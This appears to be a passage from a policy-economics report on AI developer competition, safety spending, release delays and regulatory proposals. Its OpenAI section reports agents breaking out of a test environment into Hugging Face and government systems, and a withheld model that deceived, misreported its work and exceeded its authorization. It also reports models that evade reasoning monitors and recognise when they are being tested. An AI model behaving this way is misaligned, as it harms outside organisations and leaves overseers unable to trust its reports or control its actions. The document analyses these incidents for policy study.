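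The follower's choice changes only when it pays for enough of the harm. If delay costs 8 a month, paying 25 percent of the harm has no effect, because the first month of prevention would save the follower only 6. At 50 percent, that month would save it 12, so it delays the release from three months to four.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

Some evidence suggests that people want more reliable models. EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses* reports a 2025 survey by the company Pearl, in which 61 percent of millennials and 42 percent of Generation Z said they would pay for AI if it gave better and more accurate answers. But respondents did not have to pay anything when they said so, and accuracy benefits the buyer.

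Companies that already pay for AI have begun to resist its price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early investor in Anthropic says customers are noticing how much they spend on Claude, and the chief executive of another company calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". The article also cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 percent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. These buyers may still pay for a model that makes fewer expensive mistakes, but they are unlikely to pay extra to protect third parties.

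Anthropic's commercial success is the best-known argument that customers will pay for safety. In July 2026 it received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which rates AI companies on their safety practices, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. But a company with popular models can afford more safety work, so the grade could partly result from commercial success.

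Anthropic's growth was disappointing in the quarter that began that month, and Mowshowitz linked this to models that compared less well with rivals'. Its top safety grade evidently didn't make up for the difference, which suggests that customers care more about performance, though one quarter is weak evidence.

None of this evidence measures what buyers would pay to reduce harm to other people. Researchers could test this directly by offering customers two models that are equally useful to them, one of which is harder for criminals to misuse, and measuring how much more they pay for the safer one. Economic theory suggests that most would pay little, because they don't bear the harm themselves.

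### What developers spend

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI used about 12 percent.

The 6 percent probably understates the effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing doesn't measure the company's total commitment. Researchers' time and salaries would be a useful second measure. The figure also doesn't separate work that improves the product from work that mainly protects outsiders, which is the distinction that matters here.

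A week of data from one company also can't show how competition affects spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced these measures, says the company would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down. This implies that competition partly determines the numbers, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

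In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought it played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that reading is right, Anthropic probably didn't expect new shareholders to welcome such costs.

### Reliability, incidents and spillovers

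Optimists argue that competition will lead developers to fund much of the necessary safety work, because reliable models sell better, incidents drive customers away, and safety research often improves products.

The best evidence that customers pay for alignment work concerns reliability. People strongly preferred InstructGPT, and businesses have good reason to want models that obey them. Fortune uses the heading "Safety leads to sales" for its description of Anthropic's research on keeping models to human intentions and on problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. A company is harmed directly when its AI agent obeys a stranger's hidden instructions, so it will pay to prevent this. The GPT-4o episode shows that this argument applies only to faults that buyers notice.

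Incidents put less commercial pressure on a developer when they harm people other than its customers. Customers may leave a developer whose model deletes their files, but a hospital that loses its records to an attacker may never learn which model the attacker used. Even if it does, it may not be a customer of that developer, and the developer's customers have lost nothing. A scandal could still cost the developer sales, especially to companies that worry about their own reputations. That gives the developer a reason to prevent harms that people could trace to its model, and perhaps also to make such harms harder to trace.

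Spillovers also occur, as InstructGPT showed, but a developer that funds safety research to improve its products will choose the projects most likely to do that. Suppose that in the example above each month of quality work also reduced external harm by 10 percent. Three months of quality work would lower the harm from 48 to 35, which helps outsiders, but a single month of prevention would lower it to 24.

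The optimists' case is stronger now that developers rely heavily on their own models, because they suffer from hidden faults before any customer does. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic checks its agents' actions before they happen, and in August its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A model that deceived its users would also deceive Anthropic's own researchers, so the company has a selfish reason to study deception even if no customer asks for it. That incentive doesn't extend to misuse by paying customers, which doesn't harm the developer's own work.

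### When a developer has to count external harm

Liability makes external harm a cost to the developer only to the extent that the developer expects to pay. Victims have to find out which model was involved and prove that it made a difference, and a court may hold the attacker responsible instead. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. If a catastrophe would do damage equal to ten times the company's worth, full liability gives the company about the same incentive as paying for a tenth of the harm. In the example, that incentive is too small to justify even one month of prevention. Liability is therefore likely to work better for moderate harms with a clear cause than for catastrophes.

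A company can also bind itself to consider outsiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but doesn't specify how much lower. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so a victim of misuse can't. Anthropic also wants the law to back up good intentions. One of the five goals in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that AI safety should become "a universal practice backstopped by law".

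Outside testing can take effect before anyone is hurt. Anthropic plans to admit independent evaluators who will verify its safety practices and report incidents. If the evaluators only publish what they find, the effect depends on whether customers, investors or governments respond. If a model has to pass before release, the developer must do the work whatever its customers think. Suppose the follower in the example pays for none of the harm, loses 8 for each month of delay and may not release until the external harm has fallen to 24. It then spends three months on quality and one on prevention. The requirement costs it 8 and reduces the external harm by 24.

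Such a requirement is only as effective as its test. If the evaluators used a benchmark that mainly tracks capability, the follower could pass by spending all its time on quality, and the external harm would still be 48.

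## OpenAI's responses to rivals in December 2025 and September 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI hurried out a new model about three weeks after Google released a strong one. In September 2026 it withheld a model that was nearly ready, and Anthropic released one the same day. OpenAI had the same chief executive and much the same rivals both times, but by the second its models had become far more powerful, and some of them had caused trouble outside the company.

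### The code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many standard tests. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported. He postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, a feature that prepares a personal daily briefing. He asked staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, better suited to each user and able to answer a wider range of questions.

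In the code red, Altman asked mostly for quality that users would notice, rather than for speed. To work on this, OpenAI put off products that could have brought in new income.

OpenAI also released a new model quickly. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates GPT-5.2 to 11 December, ten days after the memo and 29 days after GPT-5.1. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and brought it forward because of Gemini 3. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

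Simo's account and the newspapers' accounts differ less than they seem to. The memo came ten days before the release, so it could affect only the last stage of the work. If The Verge was right about the original release date, the rush shortened work on GPT-5.2 by a few weeks at most.

GPT-5.2 had at least one known safety defect when OpenAI released it. The version that reasons before answering resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but the faster "instant" version resisted them less well than GPT-5.1's instant version, though still better than an instant version of GPT-5 from October. OpenAI attributed some of the failures to faulty grading. The rest seemed to reflect a real decline in how the model handled some requests for illicit help, which the company said it would investigate "for future updates". OpenAI might have released the model with this defect even if Google had done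 nothing, so the decline doesn't prove that the code red reduced safety.

On the day of the release, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's numbers less than the company had feared. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey similarly overestimated how much they would lose by finishing second.

### Less time for testing

Concern about haste at OpenAI predated the code red. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had days to test a new model for dangerous abilities, down from months. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and one tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing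 periods.

OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for, such as those that GPT-4's testers took two months to find.

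The newspaper also reported a complaint that OpenAI sometimes ran its safety tests on an earlier version of a model than the one it released. The company said the two versions were basically identical.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

By September 2026 OpenAI was selling agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves. Several had gone where they had no permission to go. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, lists three incidents:

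- Agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Agents gained unauthorized access to Australian government systems.
- Agents used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to get around restrictions on their network access.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and presented it as much better at staying within its authorized limits. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour.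 But it was harder to monitor, because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of 21 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it is withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
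| 29 September | OpenAI holds its developer conference, and AI executives meet President Trump |
| 26 October | An outside laboratory begins testing GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

OpenAI paused training after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

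A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In OpenAI's tests, it did worse at describing its own actions accurately and at staying within what the user had authorized, sometimes even trying to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

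Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that she also cited high levels of deception and a failure to check back with the user. An agent that keeps looking for ways round obstacles finishes more tasks, but some of those obstacles are there to limit what it does.

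OpenAI held back only its most capable model and kept releasing others. It published safety results for updated versions of Sol and Luna on 7 October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and for the new GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### What OpenAI released instead

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. OpenAI presented it mainly as a better and cheaper tool for professional work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Its input and output prices were only 20 percent lower, so much of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens.

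OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this test, at 5 percent of the cost. Fable's result leaves out nine tasks that a fallback model had handled, which makes the comparison less exact. By the same figures, GPT-6 Astra had already scored 0.3 points higher than Fable 5.2. On this test at least, the delay had not left OpenAI with a worse product. But OpenAI chose which results to announce, and a single test is weak evidence of how two models compare in general.

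It is much less clear whether the extra time fixed the faults that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new system card, in which the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is similar to one of the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, but comparing them would require its scores.

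The tests may also have become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

OpenAI found that the new models, like the instant version of GPT-5.2, resisted jailbreaks less well. Unlike the year before, it responded before release by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, although Mowshowitz writes that this only partly solved the problem.

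At least one outside tester had more time than the Financial Times had described in 2025. SecureBio, which assesses whether AI could help people misuse biology, received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. One of its tests asks a model to help get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version, running without its separate biology filters, refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every one. Versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the fix added a second layer of protection in case someone got past the filters.

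SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Keverenge reports that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, answering complaints about the model, said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days. Those changes may have had nothing to do with biology, and OpenAI may have repeated the relevant tests itself. But they raise again a complaint made in 2025, that outsiders don't always test the version customers receive.

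No good public figures show how many customers OpenAI gained or lost through the delay. As a rough guide, the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter imply, at their central estimate, that releasing the same model 17 to 47 days late would cost it 14 to 34 percent of its lifetime revenue there. To make up for that, GPT-6.2 Astra had to improve on GPT-6.1 Astra by about as much as the best model on sale normally improves over the same period. Lower prices would have helped, and most of OpenAI's customers switch less readily than OpenRouter's do. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* describes users as impatient for the new Astra, which suggests at least some waited.

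### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI was probably not reacting to Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. It had already run the tests and had not planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra until October. Sonnet 5.5 was also not Astra's closest competitor. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6.1 Sol and a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. The shared date means little, because the two companies had also released new models on the same day the week before, according to a headline on Yicai, the Chinese news site that published 吕's article.

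If anything, competition was a reason for OpenAI not to wait. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had noted in early September that OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals. The decision to wait is therefore evidence that a developer will sometimes delay a release despite competition, but not that competition caused the delay.

Customers would have noticed at least one of the faults, because they are usually the first to suffer when an agent exceeds its instructions. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had told buyers that they could delegate tasks to GPT-6 Astra with greater confidence, and a successor that needed closer supervision would have been a worse product for that work. This explanation fits the overreach better than the misreporting, which customers often can't detect. OpenAI also later released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model failed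 to mention known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, so a decline in honesty was not always enough to stop a release.

Fear of another incident is the explanation with the most direct support. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to act without permission was the same kind of fault that had let earlier agents into other organizations' systems. The training pause also supports this explanation. Customers don't use a model that is still in training, so if OpenAI had worried only about sales, it could have kept training and repaired the model before release. Jain said that development had to be safe "whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users".

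OpenAI was already dealing with the consequences of the earlier incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that fifteen state attorneys general had ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company's new safety monitoring increased its use of computing power by 20 percent. OpenAI had also shown well before September that it was willing to hold back a model for safety reasons. It delayed GPT-6 Astra itself earlier in the year because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to The Next Web (2026).

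Political pressure could have strengthened that willingness, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was to attend the White House meeting the next day. Confirming that a model had failed a safety test made the company look responsible at a convenient moment. But OpenAI confirmed the story only after the Wall Street Journal broke it, so it is unclear whether the company chose the date. The meeting also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI withheld the model, because the release wasn't planned until October and the company could have kept quiet and decided after the meeting. The meeting seems more likely to have affected how OpenAI talked about the decision than to have caused it.

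Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and launching a model that had just failed the company's own tests would have made that call look insincere. He may have expected rivals to show similar restraint, which would have made waiting less of a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had published a post on 18 August about pacing the development of models with dangerous cyber abilities, so the idea was not a response to the pressure of late September. The failed tests explain why OpenAI held back this model while releasing others before and after it, which a general wish to slow down would not.

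OpenAI may also have known that a better model was close. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra four weeks after the decision, so OpenAI must already have been working on it for some time. Davis (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal's article, writes that OpenAI intended to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further research, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be a repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI expected to have a replacement by November, dropping GPT-6.1 Astra risked only a few weeks of sales and saved the cost of releasing two flagship models in quick succession.

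Having a replacement coming soon makes it easier to be cautious but isn't a reason to be, so it complements fear of another incident as an explanation more than it competes with it. How much the replacement mattered depends on what OpenAI expected in September. Training of its most advanced models was on hold, so the company may not have known when it would have something better to sell. Internal forecasts from that week would help to settle the question. If OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 while expecting the next Astra model to be six months away, the decision was a much bigger sacrifice than it looks in hindsight.

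## Rules that refer to rivals: safety promises, release standards and waiting periods

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under its own rules, which it could change. OpenAI and Anthropic have made such rules depend on what their rivals do, and in November 2026 both proposed limits that would bind their rivals too.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities that the company tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs before release. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards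 stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This is fair for misuse if the rival's model is about as useful to a criminal as OpenAI's would be. It doesn't apply to accidents, because an agent that breaks into someone's computers on its own does additional harm whatever other developers have released.

Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training or delay the release of new models when its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. As Qi recounts, Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, explained that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. TIME reported that under the new policy Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and would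 delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Because leads among American developers rarely exceed a few months, Anthropic would lose its lead after a short wait, so the promise to delay is unlikely to produce a long one.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley uses rough numbers to make the case for continuing development. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company develops the technology quickly, and 60 percent if someone else does. The careful company would then lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. But every developer can regard itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right.

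Clauses like these can lead one company to rush because another did. OpenAI's conditions limit this, since they never allow it to be the least careful developer, but the least careful developer still affects what OpenAI permits itself. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because each developer considers only what its own release adds to the risk from everyone else's. If five developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the existing risk by 9 percent, which it considers too little to matter, together they raise it by 54 percent.

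A developer's policy could instead commit it to stricter safeguards if its rivals adopt them too. This is closer to how firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models slow each other down.

### How small an advantage starts a race

A promise has to withstand the temptation to go first, and Qi's model suggests that even a slight advantage creates a strong one. The running example (γ = 2 and r = 0.2) gave the first mover 70 percent of the market. Solving the same equation for other shares gives these results:

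| First mover's share of the market | First release (months) | Quality at release (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.4 | 91 |
| 51% | 10.0 | 81 |
| 55% | 6.3 | 65 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 51 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 32 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 8 |

An advantage of one percentage point brings the release forward by more than four months. Near the best release date, another month of work adds very little to a firm's profit, so a tiny gain in market share is enough to make up for skipping it.

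A lone firm would release at 14.4 months. If the first mover gets 70 percent, two firms that could both commit to that date would each earn two thirds more than they do in the race. But each would still have an incentive to release first, so a promise that nobody can check or enforce has no effect in this model.

### Standards, charges and delays

A quality standard removes the temptation by making early release illegal. Suppose the first mover gets a 70 percent share and regulators require 80 percent of the quality ceiling. Both firms release after nearly ten months, as soon as the standard allows, because a firm that waited longer would leave the larger share to its rival. Qi's ideal standard is stricter, at about 93 percent. Both firms reach it after about sixteen months, the best release date for society in the model.

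Without a standard, the follower in Qi's model would wait and release a product at 91 percent of the ceiling, so a standard of 80 percent makes the second product somewhat worse and the first much better. The exchange is still good, because total harm to outsiders falls from 0.47 to 0.08 in the model's units. But the ideal standard improves social welfare, as Qi measures it, by only about half as much as Qi calculates, because Qi assumes that both firms would otherwise release early.

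Charging each firm for the harm its product does is less effective, because both firms still want to be first. In this example, the charge raises the quality of the first product from 32 to 54 percent of the ceiling.

Qi argues that a compulsory delay makes products worse. Regulators usually need the developer to freeze a model while they examine it, so that they test the same version customers receive. If the examination takes a month, Qi argues, firms would submit their models a month earlier to keep the same release date. The first firm would then stop work after 1.3 months instead of 2.3, and its product's quality would fall from 32 percent of the ceiling to 19 percent.

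The payoffs in the paper don't support this, because under them a short delay either wastes time or has no effect. A month's wait reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the date at which the firms are indifferent between the two. The first firm still stops work after 2.3 months, and the same product comes out a month later. Firms would submit a month early only if they could keep improving their models during the examination, the case in which Qi expects a delay to help. They would then release the same product on the same date as before.

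A waiting period during which the AI model is frozen could still reduce quality, for reasons the basic model leaves out. If one competitor is beyond the regulator's reach, a firm under the rule has to submit its model earlier to stay ahead. Progress is also uncertain, and a developer that finds a fault during the examination must either release the faulty model or start the wait again. OpenAI's changes to GPT-6.2 Astra in the last few days before release would have restarted such a wait. Under a quality standard, a developer can keep working until its model passes.

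The case for a standard also rests on the doubtful assumption that a better product wins no extra customers. This exaggerates the temptation to rush in markets where buyers notice quality, like the one Dutta and colleagues describe. Regulators therefore have more reason to set standards for harm to outsiders than for reliability that customers can judge themselves.

The other assumption is that a better model is always safer. If a more capable model is also more useful to attackers, a rule that demands higher quality could increase harm. A safety standard therefore has to test for dangerous behaviour directly, and such tests are hard to write. Qi notes that the European Union's technical standards for AI have been repeatedly postponed, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work like a simple delay.

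### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes a federal law that combines a standard with a delay. It has five main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models.
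- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A new model with much greater abilities could not help to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this period.
- The government would limit how fast the most advanced models improve.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei considers two methods for the last of these. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block more capable models until safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

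The 60-to-90-day wait is meant to prevent AI models from building ever better successors without human involvement. Unlike the delay in Qi's model, it restricts what a developer does with an AI model internally. The developer could sell the AI model from the first day, so the wait doesn't reduce sales of it. The wait does slow the developer's next AI model, but the developer need not fall behind if every rival has to wait as well.

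Developers might still try to weaken the rule. Each would want to finish training early to start the waiting period, even if its model would benefit from more work. Since the wait applies only to models with significantly greater abilities, a developer might also avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These are median estimates with a wide range around them. The group assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement, however small, so that developers could not avoid the wait by advancing in steps.

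Lifland welcomes the wait but thinks it is much too short, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years. The United States doesn't have a lead of many years over China, so Lifland wants an early pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a delay of three and a half to five months would use up about 30 to 83 percent of such a lead. But they might slow down too if they depend on copying American methods.

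Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate because the waits would add up to only twelve weeks even over six more generations of models. Lifland estimates an even smaller gain of about two weeks for the automation of AI research and four for white-collar work, but sees some value in practising the method.

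A voluntary wait is also weaker than a law because it does not bind rivals. If Anthropic sold a model during those 14 days, a rival could use it for AI research before Anthropic did, unless the terms of sale prevented this.

### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January.

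Some reports described the pretraining delay as a delayed release. Johnson, for example, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. Anthropic did pause the general release of new frontier models, but that is a separate measure, which lasts until its filters against misuse improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes the two. The pretraining delay concerns a model that didn't yet exist, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers can still buy all of Anthropic's current models.

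Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay.

If that estimate is right, the delay also does little to weaken Anthropic's position in the race. The delay's main benefit would then have to come from better security and alignment when training begins, which the estimate doesn't measure and which depend largely on how Anthropic uses the time. According to Constantin, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. That transfer could matter more than the six-week delay, particularly if it lasts.

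Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but evaluators inside the company could check by comparing its earlier plans with how it used its computers in November and December. Either way, the announcement gave rivals a chance to respond, which they didn't have when Anthropic quietly held back Claude in 2022.

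### Limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal came out on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The proposal combines a maximum for capability with a minimum for safeguards, while Qi's standard is a minimum that a product has to reach before release.

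Developers that had reached a limit of this kind could no longer win customers with a more capable model, so they would have more reason to compete on reliability or price. If each developer could exceed the limit once its own safeguards were good enough, developers would also compete to improve their safeguards. But they would still race to reach the limit, and if the safety test were easy to satisfy, the first developer to exceed the limit would have as much reason to hurry as before.

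The limit also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on its own unpublished code. They correspond to a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and about 2.1 at the point when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Developers would not pass the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a definite milestone.

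Kaplan replied for Anthropic that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful results, and Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous. Anthropic estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scored 142.5. The difference came from later training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it.

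The companies could solve the first problem by giving an independent body a common set of unpublished text. The second is harder to solve because developers will put their effort into whatever the limit doesn't measure. Testing what finished models can do would also cover later training, but developers could make a model look weaker than it is, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

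The Rupture Brief also points out that the OpenAI essays name no outside body to check compliance. This is a serious omission because the limit depends on rivals, and a developer that suspects others of cheating has a reason to cheat too. OpenAI's April 2025 clause similarly lets it respond to a rival's weaker safeguards.

### Whether the companies want protection from competition

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. In September Sacks had argued that product liability should discipline AI companies and that they did not need a government approval system. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*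 (Constantin, 2026) describes how the companies could slow down without asking for anything in return.

The charge is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic or OpenAI. The wait before internal use would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, and rivals that are behind could use the time to catch up. A law that applied only to the most advanced models would also exempt most small companies until they developed such models.

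A rule that a company supports out of self-interest is not necessarily bad. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a dangerous race want regulation because each would be better off if its rivals slowed down. Asking whom a rule restricts is therefore a more useful test for regulatory capture than asking whether its supporters would benefit.

Amodei wants the law to add to liability rather than replace it. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to impose stricter ones. A company looking for protection would probably ask for the opposite. Sacks's alternative, liability alone, would do little to prevent catastrophes whose damages a company could not pay.

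### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down when no law requires it may break the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a coordinated pause as one of the hard cases, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output. Courts usually condemn price fixing and similar agreements automatically, but for most other agreements they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies can't be sure which approach a court would take to a pause, and that uncertainty alone may deter them.

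The suspicion has an economic basis. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the AI market, an agreement to release less often could make developers richer and leave their customers worse off, even if it did not improve safety.

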